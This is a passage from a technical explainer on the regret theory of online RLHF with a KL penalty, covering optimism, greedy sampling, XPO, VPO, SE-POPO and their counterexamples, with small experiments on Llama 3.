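The speed-up comes from the way the regularized objective penalizes mistakes. For a single prompt, the earlier formula for J(π) implies that the regularized regret of one round is β times the KL divergence of the learned policy π̂ from the optimal policy π⋆:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = β · KL(π̂ ‖ π⋆).

In the three-answer example (true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, with β = 0.5), the estimate (0.75, 0.75, 0) gives a divergence of 0.109. Multiplying this by β gives the gap of 0.054.

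The next step relates this divergence to the error in the reward. Write e(y) for the estimated reward of answer y minus its true reward. Now move gradually from the truth to the estimate by adding a fraction s of the error, and let π_s be the optimal policy for that intermediate reward. Differentiating the divergence along this path and integrating gives

gap = (1/β) · ∫₀¹ s · Var_s(e) ds,

where Var_s(e) is the variance of the error over answers from π_s. A variance is never larger than the average square, and s integrates to one half. The gap is therefore at most 1/(2β) times the largest average squared error along the path. Wang and colleagues use a version with 1/β in front.

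In the example, the bound gives 0.057, close to the true gap of 0.054. If the learner halves its errors, giving the estimate (0.875, 0.625, 0), the gap falls to 0.013, about a quarter of its original size. With a tenth of the original errors, the gap is 0.0005.

Without the penalty, the loss doesn't shrink this fast. Suppose there are only two answers, equally likely under the reference policy, whose true rewards differ by d. The learner has the right size for the difference but the wrong sign. A learner that maximizes reward alone then picks the worse answer and loses d. With the penalty, the policy hedges between the two, and the regularized gap is d · tanh(d/(2β)):

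| True difference d | Loss without penalty | Gap at β = 0.02 | Gap at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000025 | 0.000001 |

The squaring starts only once the error is smaller than β. For a difference of 0.1 and a β of 0.02, the penalty has almost no effect.

Statistical errors typically shrink like 1/√t after t observations. If the loss in round t is proportional to the error, the total over T rounds is about 2√T, or 2,000 for a million rounds. If the loss is proportional to the squared error, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to about log T, or 14 for a million rounds. The improvement from √T to log T comes entirely from squaring the error.

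This argument is incomplete, though, because an estimate improves at the rate 1/√t only for answers the learner keeps trying, while the bound involves answers the new policy might give. A proof has to connect these two sets of answers, and researchers have done so in two ways.

### Optimism

Zhao and colleagues use *optimism*: the learner adds a bonus to each estimated reward, large enough that the result is very likely above the true reward. Uncertain answers get the largest bonus, so the learner tries them more often. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, give a simple version for K arms and no prompts. It assumes that each trial returns a noisy numerical reward instead of a comparison. In each round, the learner does the following:

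1. For every arm a, count the trials so far, n(a), and average the observed rewards.
2. Add the bonus √(2·log(TK/δ)/n(a)), and cut the sum off at 0 and 1.
3. Give each arm its reference probability times exp(optimistic reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.
4. Draw an arm from this policy and observe its reward.

With 100 arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, the bonus is 0.65 after 100 trials of an arm and 0.065 after 10,000.

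Optimism helps the proof as well as the exploration. If the estimate is too high for every answer, then e is never negative, and each step along the path from truth to estimate moves probability towards answers with larger errors. The average squared error is therefore largest at the end of the path, under the policy that the learner is about to use. Any error that causes regret is then an error on answers that the learner is likely to sample, so the data will soon correct it. The eluder dimension d limits how often this can happen, and the regularized regret is

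O((1/β) · d · log(N·T)).

Zhao and colleagues also prove a logarithmic bound for decisions over several steps. Their results are for numerical rewards, but they say the results extend readily to preferences. Wang and colleagues made such an extension for the Bradley–Terry model. They bound the regret of their optimistic algorithm by the smaller of d/β and √(d·T), up to logarithmic factors.

### How strong the penalty has to be

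For K arms, Ji and colleagues determined almost exactly how regret depends on the penalty. If β is at least √(K/T), the regularized regret of the algorithm above is at most of order

(K/β) · log²T,

up to logarithms of K and 1/δ. The more general theorem of Zhao and colleagues gives K² in place of K, which is a hundred times larger for 100 arms. If β is smaller than √(K/T), the bound is √(K·T·log T), much as in a bandit problem without a penalty.

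The threshold fits the two-answer example. If T trials are spread over K arms, each arm gets about T/K trials, which leaves an error of about √(K/T). When β is smaller than that, errors never get small enough during the T rounds for the squaring to take effect.

Ji and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better. They consider problems in which half of the arms have a reward slightly above or below 1/2, by about √(K/t). After t rounds, the learner can't reliably tell which of these arms are the good ones. The policy gives each arm a probability of about 1/K, so a single misjudged arm costs little, about 1/(βt). But there are on the order of K misjudged arms, which brings the gap in round t to about K/(βt). Adding this up from round K/β², when the squaring starts, to round T gives a lower bound of order

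(K/β) · log(β²·T/K).

The hard reward differences shrink as t grows, so no fixed pair of rewards is difficult in every round. The proof therefore spreads the possible rewards over a continuous interval, which contains hard cases at every scale. Once T is far above K/β², the lower bound is close to (K/β)·log T, which is a factor of log T below the upper bound. Ji and colleagues suspect that this gap arises because the upper bound must hold with high probability and not just on average.

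Here are the rates for 100 arms and a million rounds, with all constants set to one. The threshold √(K/T) is then 0.01.

| β | Upper rate (K/β)·log²T | Upper rate √(KT·log T) | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,000 | 37,000 | 920 |
| 0.1 | 190,000 | 37,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.01 | 1,900,000 | 37,000 | 2,200 |

At β = 0.01, the formula (K/β)·log(β²T/K) gives zero, so the last entry uses the lower bound for weak penalties, which is √(KT)/log K at this point. Without the logarithms, the two upper bounds would meet at β = 0.01, but with them they already cross near β = 0.5. The proof of the √T bound doesn't depend on β, so the smaller of the two upper bounds applies in each row. For β = 0.1, that is the √T bound.

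The constants are also large. After a million rounds, with the explicit constants from the proofs and 95% confidence, the logarithmic bound at β = 1 is about 2 million and the √T bound is about 350,000. A learner that never left the reference policy would lose at most 0.123 per round at this β, or 123,000 in total, so neither upper bound is useful at that point. The √T bound becomes smaller than that learner's maximum loss after roughly nine million rounds, and the logarithmic bound becomes smaller than the √T bound after about 70 million.

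In simulations, the change in growth appears much earlier. Ji and colleagues ran the algorithm on problems with four arms for a million rounds and took the worst regret over many differences in reward. Without a penalty, regret grew like √T. With β between 0.002 and 0.2, its growth slowed over time, more so with stronger penalties.

### Letting the policy explore by itself

Optimism needs an uncertainty bonus for every answer, which is easy to compute for 100 arms but usually not for a large class of reward functions. The alternative, *greedy sampling*, uses no bonus. The learner fits the reward, computes the optimal policy for that estimate and samples from it.

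In an ordinary bandit problem, greedy choices can fail badly because a learner that always picks the arm with the highest average may never return to the best arm if its first few rewards are low. The KL penalty prevents this. For rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio of an optimal policy's probabilities to the reference policy's lies between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β), as Wu and colleagues observe. The lower limit ensures exploration, because the policy gives every answer at least e^(−1/β) of its reference probability, however low its estimated reward. At β = 0.5 this fraction is 13.5%, so each of the three answers in the example keeps a probability of at least 4.5%. The learner will therefore sample each one about 450 times or more in 10,000 rounds. Each also appears about 3,300 more times among the second answers, which Wu and colleagues draw from the reference policy.

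The limits on the ratio also fill the gap in the proof. An answer that matters for the regret of the new policy can't be extremely rare in the data, because the old and new policies both stay within these limits. One can therefore convert an average error under one policy into an average error under another at the price of a constant factor. For the Bradley–Terry model, Wu and colleagues obtain a regret of

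O(e^(1/β) · d · log(N·T/δ)).

(They also prove a logarithmic bound for preferences that don't come from a hidden reward.) The theorem statement omits part of the dependence on β. Wang and colleagues traced the constants through the proof and found a factor of (1/β)·e^(2/β), and Ji and colleagues list the same factor.

In simulations with six answers, five features and β = 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling's regret was slightly higher than optimism's but grew at about the same rate.

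### Removing the eluder dimension

Wang and colleagues showed that greedy sampling doesn't need the eluder dimension at all. The usual argument asks how surprising each new answer is, given the earlier data. Theirs uses the fact that every earlier round was informative about the current policy:

1. The regret in round t is at most 1/β times the average squared error under some policy on the path between the truth and the estimate.
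2. The probabilities that this policy and any earlier policy give to an answer differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β). The squared error under the new policy is therefore at most e^(2/β) times the squared error under any earlier one.
3. A standard result for fitted functions limits the squared errors under all earlier policies, added together, to a constant times log(N·T/δ).
4. Averaging over the t − 1 earlier rounds gives a squared error of order e^(2/β)·log(N·T/δ)/t.

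Summing over t gives a second logarithm in place of d. Multiplying by the 1/β from the first step then gives the final bound, which has the same form for numerical rewards and for comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model.

This trade is worthwhile only if the penalty is strong. The factor (1/β)·e^(2/β) is about 7 at β = 1 but about 5 billion at β = 0.1. For numerical rewards, Wang and colleagues compare the two guarantees directly. The greedy bound is smaller than the optimistic one roughly when e^(2/β)·log T is smaller than the eluder dimension d. With a million rounds, d must exceed about 100 at β = 1, 750 at β = 0.5, and 6.7 billion at β = 0.1.

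For a rich class of functions, d may well be in the thousands or more, so the result is a real improvement at the upper end of this range. But at InstructGPT's β of 0.01 to 0.02, the factor has more than 40 digits. The exponential is not purely an artefact of the proof, since Xie and colleagues showed that online DPO, which also relies on its policy's own randomness, can need exponentially many rounds in 1/β.

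Wang and colleagues also compared both methods on a small problem with numerical rewards, three prompts, three answers and five candidate reward functions. They varied β from 2 down to 0.0005 and ran 5,000 rounds for each value. Greedy sampling had clearly lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate, but optimism did better when it was weak. Under a weak penalty, the greedy policy concentrated on a few answers and could stay with inferior ones. The direction of the effect matches the theory, but five candidate functions are too few to test what happens when d is large.

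*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the exponential factor in another way. It describes each answer by p known features and assumes that the available answers vary enough in every direction of feature space. A number C measures this variation. With greedy sampling, the regret is then of order (p⁴/(β·C))·log²T up to further logarithmic factors, or p²·√(T/C) if that is smaller.

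Their result also holds for penalties other than the KL divergence, as long as the penalty is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Their proof doesn't use the explicit formula for the optimal policy. Instead, it relates the gap X to the estimation error E and the distance D between the learned policy and the policy that competes best against it. An error can cause a large gap only if the two policies are far apart, so X is at most of order D·E + E². The curvature of the penalty also keeps D below a multiple of √(X/β). Substituting this bound into the first and solving for X shows that X is at most of order E²/β when the penalty is weak. The squaring comes from the curvature, so developers can keep the fast rate with a different strongly convex penalty, such as one that leads to more varied answers.

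### What the regret leaves out

All of these bounds are on regularized regret, which can be zero even when the learner loses reward in every round. In the three-answer example, it loses about 0.21 per round. Ji and colleagues caution that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret may not have optimal ordinary regret.

One might hope to get both by making β small, since the two gaps then differ by little, at most β·log K for K arms and a uniform reference policy. Over T rounds, the ordinary regret is at most of order

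(K/β)·log²T + β·T·log K.

A smaller β reduces the second term and increases the first. Up to logarithms, the sum is smallest when β is about √(K/T), and it is then of order √(K·T), the usual rate for bandits without a penalty. So the lower bound for ordinary reward still holds, and the penalty only speeds up learning of a different target, which allows some inferior answers by design.

Regularized regret measures what developers care about if they want the model to stay varied and close to its starting point. If they use the penalty only to stabilize training and would prefer the best answer every time, the logarithmic regret bound overstates how well the learner is doing.

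### Scoring only the top answer

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, makes the opposite objection to regularized regret, arguing that log T is too pessimistic. Regularized regret keeps growing until the learner has every probability in its policy right. But some developers use the fitted reward to rank candidate answers and pick the best, so they only need the right answer to come first. Kang measures *temperature-zero regret*, which is the true reward of the best answer minus the true reward of the answer that the fitted reward ranks highest.

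The measures can disagree sharply. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, they give these losses for one round:

| Estimated rewards | Regularized gap | Ordinary gap of the policy | Temperature-zero regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.8, 0 | 0.079 | 0.347 | 0.5 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0 | 0.034 | 0.303 | 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 (the truth) | 0 | 0.212 | 0 |

The estimate barely changes between the first two rows, but the temperature-zero regret drops from 0.5 to zero. In the second row, the learner still has much to learn about the rewards, but none of it affects which answer ranks first.

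Kang proves that for greedy sampling, the total expected temperature-zero regret stays below a fixed number, however many rounds the learner runs. The proof assumes a minimum reward gap between the best answer and all others. Under this assumption, any candidate reward function that ranks the wrong answer first also predicts people's choices worse than the true reward function does, by at least a fixed amount γ. The learner only has to rule out such candidates, and the chance that one of them still fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Because that chance shrinks so quickly, the expected regret over all rounds has a finite sum, and offline training on answers from the reference policy needs only on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons instead of 1/ε.

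This is compatible with the result of Yue and colleagues that regret in dueling bandits must grow at least like log T even when the best arm has a clear lead, because the two settings count regret differently. In a dueling bandit, regret grows every time the learner shows an inferior arm, and the learner has to keep showing some of them to remain sure of its choice. In Kang's setting, the randomized policy also samples inferior answers forever, which keeps the data informative, but those answers don't count toward regret. Ignoring them is reasonable if the comparisons come from paid raters during training and the product later shows only top-ranked answers. It is less reasonable if users receive the sampled answers, as they do when a chatbot draws its replies from its policy.

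The fixed number can also be very large, even in a simple case. Suppose three answers have rewards of either (1, 0.5, 0) or (0.5, 1, 0), and the learner only has to find out which. A few dozen comparisons of the first two answers would probably be enough to tell, but Kang's formula gives a bound of about 1.7 billion at β = 0.5. Most of this comes from converting between policies, as in the proofs for greedy sampling, but here the conversion factor is raised to a higher power. For rewards centred on zero with a maximum size of B, the bound contains a factor of e^(8B/β).

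The theorem also depends on four assumptions. Two are common in this literature, namely realizability and a *compact* class of reward functions. For a neural network, compactness roughly means that the weights stay within fixed limits.

The third assumption, a minimum distance or *margin*, requires the best answer to beat every other possible answer by some fixed amount for practically every prompt. With text, though, one can usually replace a word with a synonym and get an answer that people like just as much. Kang suggests applying the condition only to candidate answers that people can tell apart, but the theorem as stated covers every answer the reference policy can give.

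The margin must also hold for every reward function in the class, not just the true one. This is hard to reconcile with neural network reward models, whose weights can vary continuously. If the weights move gradually from a setting that ranks answer A first to one that ranks answer B first, the top answer must change somewhere along the way. At that point two answers are tied, which violates the margin. A class that satisfies the condition must therefore either consist of separate pieces, like a finite list of candidates, or contain only functions that already agree on the best answer, which leaves nothing to learn.

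Finally, the theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact best fit in every round. This is realistic for a short list of candidates, which a computer can check one by one, but training a neural network doesn't guarantee finding the best fit.

Kang's simulation does not meet the theorem's last two assumptions, as the paper acknowledges. It uses six answers and a reward function with 25 adjustable weights. The class of reward functions has no margin, because it includes the function that gives every answer a reward of zero, and the fitting is only approximate. The true reward does have a margin, because Kang generated random problems until the best answer was ahead by at least 0.2 for all 20,000 prompts. The first 46 problems were rejected. On the 47th, temperature-zero regret fell to nearly zero well before round 100, for values of β between 1/3 and 1. The effect can therefore occur when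 some of the assumptions fail, at least on a small problem with a clear best answer for every prompt.

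## How should the learner choose which answers to compare?

A comparison teaches the learner little if its result is almost certain in advance. Suppose two good answers have rewards of 10 and 9, and a poor answer has a reward of 0. When people compare the two good answers, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are usually enough to identify it. When they compare each good answer with the poor one instead, the good answers win 99.995% and 99.988% of the time. Telling these two rates apart with the same confidence takes about 110,000 comparisons for each good answer.

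If a learner always draws its second answer from the reference policy, the reference answers can end up losing nearly every comparison as the learner's own policy improves. The comparisons then provide less and less information about which of the good answers is best.

### How the slope of the sigmoid enters the bounds

Let z be the difference between two rewards and p = σ(z) the chance that the better answer wins. After n comparisons, the observed share of wins has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To convert an error in p into an error in z, one divides by the slope of the sigmoid at z, which is also p(1 − p). The standard error of the reward difference is therefore 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), and the number of comparisons needed for a given precision is proportional to the inverse of the slope,

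1/σ′(z) = e^z + 2 + e^(−z).

| Reward gap z | Better answer wins | Inverse slope | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 | 510 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

Many bounds contain the largest inverse slope over all pairs of answers, usually written κ. If the rewards span a range of width R_max, κ is about e^(R_max), so some papers write exp(R_max) instead. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces how this factor gets into the proofs. Regret depends on errors in the estimated rewards, but comparisons only limit errors in the estimated choice probabilities. To turn a bound on the probability errors into a bound on the reward errors, a proof divides by the smallest slope that could occur.

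The range of rewards can be wide when a question has one correct answer. If people prefer the correct answer to a wrong one 99.9% of the time, the two rewards differ by log 999, or about 6.9.

The factor e^(R_max) comes from how people choose between answers. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is only about 2.7, however small β is. The e^(1/β) in the bounds for greedy sampling is a separate factor that comes from the formula for the optimal policy, where it appears as e^(R_max/β).

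### What a policy's own randomness can miss

Online DPO explores passively, since it draws both answers from the current policy and has no mechanism for seeking out new ones. Xie and colleagues use a problem with two answers to prove that this can fail for a very long time. Answer a has a reward of 1 and answer b has a reward of 0.5, but the reference policy gives a with a probability of only e^(−1/(8β)), which is one in 518 when β = 0.02.

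In most rounds, then, both answers are b. Comparing b with itself gives the DPO loss the same value for every policy, so the learner has no reason to move. A gradient method that starts at the reference policy stays there, because the gradient is zero. The result is that for up to ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces is at least 1/8 below optimal:

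| β | Reference probability of the better answer | Rounds covered by the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion |

The constant probability is about 37%. The proof also assumes that the learner breaks ties in the loss in favour of the reference policy, as the gradient method would.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, restate this result in terms of coverage. For a fixed target accuracy, online DPO may need a number of comparisons of order

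min{coverage coefficient, e^(R_max/β)}.

The coverage coefficient is roughly how many reference answers one has to draw to get a good one by chance. It is about 518 in the two-answer problem with β = 0.02.

This lower bound is compatible with the logarithmic regret of greedy sampling, because the logarithmic bound describes how regret grows once T is large, while the lower bound describes what happens before that. Greedy sampling also relies on the policy's own randomness. It takes its second answer from the reference policy, but this makes no difference in the two-answer problem, where the learner's policy is still identical to the reference. With β = 0.02, online DPO can lose at least 1/8 in each of the first 259 rounds, or about 32 in total. The bound for greedy sampling allows for such a loss, since it contains the factor (1/β)·e^(2/β), which is about 10⁴⁵ at this β. Both results show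 that regret under passive exploration can grow exponentially as β shrinks, but they leave a vast range for its actual size.

### A bonus in the DPO loss

*Active exploration* looks for uncertain answers on purpose. In May 2024, three groups independently proposed ways to do this with a small change to DPO, all within a week. The algorithm of Xie and colleagues is called XPO, short for exploratory preference optimization. In each round it draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and it chooses the next policy by minimizing

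α · Σ log π(ỹ) − Σ log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))).

The formula omits the prompt for brevity. The second sum is the usual DPO loss. The first sum runs over all answers ỹ sampled from the reference policy, and α ≥ 0 sets its weight. Minimizing the first sum lowers the probability of answers the reference policy already gives, which leaves more probability for others.

In the two-answer problem with β = 0.02, answer b has a log-probability of about −0.002 under the reference policy and −18.75 under the optimal policy. After a first round in which both answers were b, the DPO part of the loss is the same for both policies, but the bonus favours the optimal one. XPO therefore tries answer a in the second round.

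The bonus is a form of optimism, although it contains no estimate of uncertainty. For a single prompt, the formula that links a policy to its reward gives

β log(π_r(y)/π₀(y)) = r(y) − β log Z.

Averaging both sides over answers from the reference policy shows that lowering the average log-probability of these answers is the same as raising β log Z minus their average reward. β log Z is the best objective value any policy can achieve if r is the true reward, so the bonus favours reward functions under which a learner could do much better than the reference policy. The DPO part still requires these reward functions to fit the comparisons.

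Xie and colleagues prove that with a suitable α, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy XPO finds in T rounds has a regularized gap of at most

c · (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(N·T/δ) · log²T / T),

where c is a constant and N is the number of policies in the class. Besides Bradley–Terry preferences, realizability and an exact minimizer of the loss in every round, the theorem assumes that |log(π(y)/π₀(y))| is at most V_max/β for every policy in the class and every answer.

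The bound is informative only if C_cov, the *coverability* of the class, is not too large. C_cov is the smallest number C such that, for some single distribution over answers, no policy in the class gives any answer more than C times its probability under that distribution. This definition does not involve the reference policy. In the two-answer problem, coverability is at most 2 for every β, because the distribution can give a and b probability 1/2 each. The coverage coefficient of the reference policy, however, grows like e^(1/(8β)) as β shrinks.

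By this bound, XPO needs about 28,000 rounds to find a policy with a gap of 1/8 there, whatever the value of β, if V_max, c and the logarithms are all set to one. Online DPO can stay stuck for 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and for 36 billion at β = 0.005. Because the bound has no factor of e^(1/β), one can also make β very small and obtain a guarantee for reward alone.

For language models, coverability can still be a problem. In general it is bounded only by the number of possible answers, and it is smaller only if the policies in the class resemble one another. For policies that depend on d fixed features through a softmax, Foster and colleagues give XPO's data requirement as d²/ε², up to logarithms and other constants. (Whether a computer can minimize XPO's loss in reasonable time is a separate question.)

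The number of comparisons needed also grows exponentially with the reward range. Solving the bound for T squares the factor e^(2R_max), giving e^(4R_max), which is about 55 for a range of 1 and about 490 million for a range of 5. Xie and colleagues describe exponential dependence on the range as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees had it too.

### A bonus that favours the wrong comparisons

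The other two methods from that week are VPO and SELM. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPO for both online and offline training. VPO adds a value term to the likelihood when fitting the reward, with a plus sign for optimism or a minus sign for pessimism. SELM (self-exploring language models), by Shenao Zhang and colleagues, extends DPO in a similar way. Xie and colleagues say that VPO's online guarantee covers linear bandits and depends exponentially on the KL parameter, and that SELM came without a bound on the number of comparisons. Li and Yan, writing later and citing a 2025 version of SELM, credit all three methods with regret of order √T, but with exponential factors such as e^(R_max/β).

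In its online form, as Li and Yan describe it, VPO works like this:

1. Draw two answers from the current policy and ask which one people prefer.
2. Choose the reward function that maximizes the log-likelihood of all comparisons plus α times a bonus. The bonus is the best objective value possible under that reward function, minus the average reward of a fixed *calibration policy*.
3. Play the optimal policy for this reward function in the next round.

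Without subtracting the calibration policy's reward, the learner could increase the bonus just by adding a constant to every reward.

Li and Yan found a problem with three answers in which this procedure explores badly. Answer a₀ has a reward of 1, and a₁ and a₂ have a reward of 0. The reference policy gives all three equally often, and the calibration policy gives a₀ more than half the time. VPO starts from the reference policy and then proceeds as follows:

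1. In the first round, both answers come from a₁ and a₂ with probability 4/9. The data then reveal nothing about a₀.
2. The bonus measures the lead over the calibration policy, which mostly gives a₀. To make this lead as large as possible, the fit gives a₀ the lowest reward allowed, 0, and gives the better-looking of the other two the highest, R_max.
3. The new policy gives a₀ a probability of at most 1/(2 + e^(R_max/β)). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 1 in 22,000.
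4. The next comparison is therefore almost certainly between a₁ and a₂ again, and the learner is back at step 2.

With probability at least 4/(9e), or about 16%, VPO stays at least 0.5 below the optimal objective value from the second round until round ½·e^(R_max/β). This holds for every positive α if R_max/β is at least 3. In the example with β = 0.1, the bound covers about 11,000 rounds, and at β = 0.02 it covers more than 10²¹.

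A learner that never updated its policy would have found a₀ almost immediately, since each pair of reference answers includes it with probability 5/9. The problem is that the bonus makes a₁ and a₂ attractive because their rewards relative to a₀ are uncertain, but the learner then compares them with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty. The example depends on the calibration policy, and the proof does not apply to a uniform one.

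### A fixed opponent that always loses

The learner can try to fix this by drawing the second answer from the calibration policy, so that each comparison reduces the uncertainty the bonus rewards. XPO does this, using the reference policy both as the calibration policy and as the source of the second answer. But Li and Yan show that this rule can also fail, for the reason given at the start of this section.

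In their second example, the answers a₀, a₁ and a₂ have rewards of 0, R_max and R_max − 2. The reference policy produces a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/M each, and a₀ otherwise. If R_max = 10, M = 10,000 and β = 0.02, the second answer is a₀ in 99.98% of rounds, and both a₁ and a₂ beat it nearly every time. As long as neither has lost, an optimistic fit gives both the maximum reward of 10, and the learner's policy divides its probability equally between them. People would choose a₁ over a₂ 88% of the time, but they almost never see the two together.

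Li and Yan prove that with constant probability, the gap stays at 0.01 or more until round min{M, ½·e^(R_max)}, which is 10,000 with these numbers. The true gap here is much larger, about 0.99. But the probability is small, about 2% here, because the proof covers only runs in which the reference policy always gives a₀ and a₀ never beats a different answer.

Coverability is at most 3 in this example, so the long delay comes from the reward range rather than from a large class. The e^(R_max) dependence in XPO's bound is therefore not only a weakness of the proof. As long as the second answer comes from a poor fixed policy, some exponential dependence on the range is unavoidable, though perhaps not as much as e^(4R_max).

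### Replacing the opponent as the learner improves

Chen and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on the reward range with an algorithm called SE-POPO. It uses the fact that a learner rarely needs a precise estimate of a large reward gap. For example, if an answer loses 99.9% of its comparisons, the learner can stop giving it after finding that it loses, without estimating the exact gap.

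SE-POPO therefore bases its bonus on winning instead of on reward. It fixes a policy that supplies the second answer, the *sampler*, and favours reward functions under which the learner's policy would beat the sampler more often. This leads to a bound on regret in winning probability, which adds up how much less often the current policy beats the sampler than the best policy would. Over T rounds it is of order

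√(d·T·log(T/d)·log(N/δ)) + β·T·KL(π⋆ ‖ π₀),

where π⋆ maximizes reward alone and d is the number of features in a linear model of people's choices. R_max does not appear, because the analysis never divides by the slope of the sigmoid. The coverage of the reference policy enters only through the KL divergence, which grows slowly. If the reference policy gives the best answer one time in a million, the divergence is 13.8.

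A policy can win nearly as often as the best policy and still earn noticeably less reward. Against a poor sampler, for example, answers with rewards of 9 and 10 both almost always win. Chen and colleagues show that a good enough sampler limits this gap. If the reward of the learner's answer is at most 1 higher than that of the sampler's, the learner's shortfall in reward is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in winning probability.

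To get a good sampler, SE-POPO divides training into about R_max intervals. The first interval uses the reference policy as the sampler, and each later interval uses the policy learned in the previous one. Suppose the best answer's reward is 10 higher than that of the sampler's answer, so the best answer wins almost every time. If the learner finds an answer whose winning rate is within 20 percentage points of that, the new answer beats the sampler's at least about 80% of the time, so its reward is higher by at least log 4, or about 1.4. The sampler's reward therefore rises by at least a constant amount in each interval until it is close enough to the best answer's for the conversion to work.

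The resulting number of comparisons for a gap of ε in reward is of order

d · R_max⁷ · log(N/δ) / ε²,

up to logarithms. The table compares the factors that depend on the reward range:

| Reward range R_max | Inverse slope | Exponential factor for XPO, e^(4R_max) | Factor for SE-POPO, R_max⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 55 | 1 |
| 5 | 150 | 490 million | 78,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.4 · 10¹⁷ | 10 million |

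The seventh power of the range is far smaller than e^(4R_max) but still large. It exceeds the inverse slope until the range reaches about 21, so a sharper analysis of a simpler method could conceivably give a better bound at moderate ranges.

The theorem assumes that the true reward is in the class and that β shrinks faster than 1/√T. For 10,000 rounds, this means a β well below 0.01. The main result also requires choice probabilities to be linear in the d features of a prompt and a pair of answers. A sigmoid of a linear reward is not linear, so d can be larger than the number of features needed to describe the reward. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other classes by replacing d with a general measure of complexity.

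In the version they actually ran, they simplified the bonus. The full one requires new answers from the policy at every training step, which was too slow, so they kept only the part that involves the sampler's answers y′:

σ(−β log(π(y′)/π₀(y′))).

This changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the guarantee still holds when β is small. Like XPO's bonus, the simplified term lowers the probability of answers the learner has already seen from its opponent. In practice, the two methods therefore differ mainly in the sigmoid around the bonus and the choice of opponent.

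### An opponent that moves every round

Li and Yan update the opponent every round instead of at intervals. Their algorithm draws one answer from the current policy and one from the previous round's policy. It also uses the current policy as the calibration policy when fitting the reward, so the bonus favours reward functions under which the learner could improve on its current policy.

The learner then avoids the failures in both counterexamples. If the policy is concentrated on the two inferior answers in the first example, the largest possible improvement comes from giving a₀ a high reward, so the learner tries a₀. In the second example, once the policy is divided between a₁ and a₂, about half of the comparisons are between those two, and a few are enough to show which one people prefer.

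The regret bound depends on how badly the reference policy disagrees with people. Li and Yan assume that if people prefer one answer to another by odds of at least τ to 1, the reference policy gives the worse answer at most M times as often as the better one. For A possible answers and no prompts, the regularized regret is then at most

(τ + M^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) · (a polynomial in A, R_max and log T).

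The exponent (β + 1)/(β + 2) is 0.505 at β = 0.02, 0.524 at β = 0.1 and 0.667 at β = 1. With a weak penalty, regret grows almost like √T, and the disagreement hardly matters. For M = 10,000, the factor M^β is 1.2 at β = 0.02. The second counterexample shows that regret can instead grow in proportion to M if the opponent is the fixed reference policy.

A stronger penalty makes this rate worse, even though the penalty makes logarithmic regret possible. The bounds are useful in different situations. When β is large compared with the reward range, factors like e^(R_max/β) are small, and the logarithmic bounds are better. Li and Yan's bound is for cases where β is small compared with the reward range. They conjecture that for preference data, avoiding the exponential factors requires accepting a slower rate in T. For rewards between 0 and 1, however, the optimistic algorithm of Wang and colleagues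 has regret of order √(d·T) without a factor of e^(1/β), so the conjecture is plausible only for wide reward ranges. SE-POPO's 1/ε² rate doesn't contradict the conjecture, because β tends to zero in that result, and at β = 0 the exponent of T in Li and Yan's bound is also 1/2.

The polynomial still makes the bound large. At β = 0, it is of order (A^(3/2)·R_max^(3/2) + A²·R_max)·√T. With 100 answers, a reward range of 10, and constants and logarithms set to one, the bound falls below the maximum possible regret, which is 10 per round, only after about 170 million rounds. The result can't be applied to text directly because it doesn't cover prompts or let the learner generalize from one answer to another. Li and Yan leave open whether the exponent is the best possible.

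### Experiments with language models

Xie and colleagues tested XPO in 2024 on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example answers. An AI preference model of the same size took the place of human raters. The baseline was *iterative DPO*, which is online DPO with a few large batches instead of many small rounds. Both methods ran for three iterations with two answers per prompt. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison that included SE-POPO, with a different set of prompts and a different model as the judge. These are the results after the third iteration:

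| Experiment | Measure | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, 2024 | AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length (%) | 27.3 | 29.4 | – |
| XPO, 2024 | Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | 24.9 | 27.2 | – |
| XPO, 2024 | GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 72.9 | 76.0 | – |
| SE-POPO, 2025 | Held-out training prompts, win rate (%) | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| SE-POPO, 2025 | AlpacaEval prompts with the training judge, win rate (%) | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
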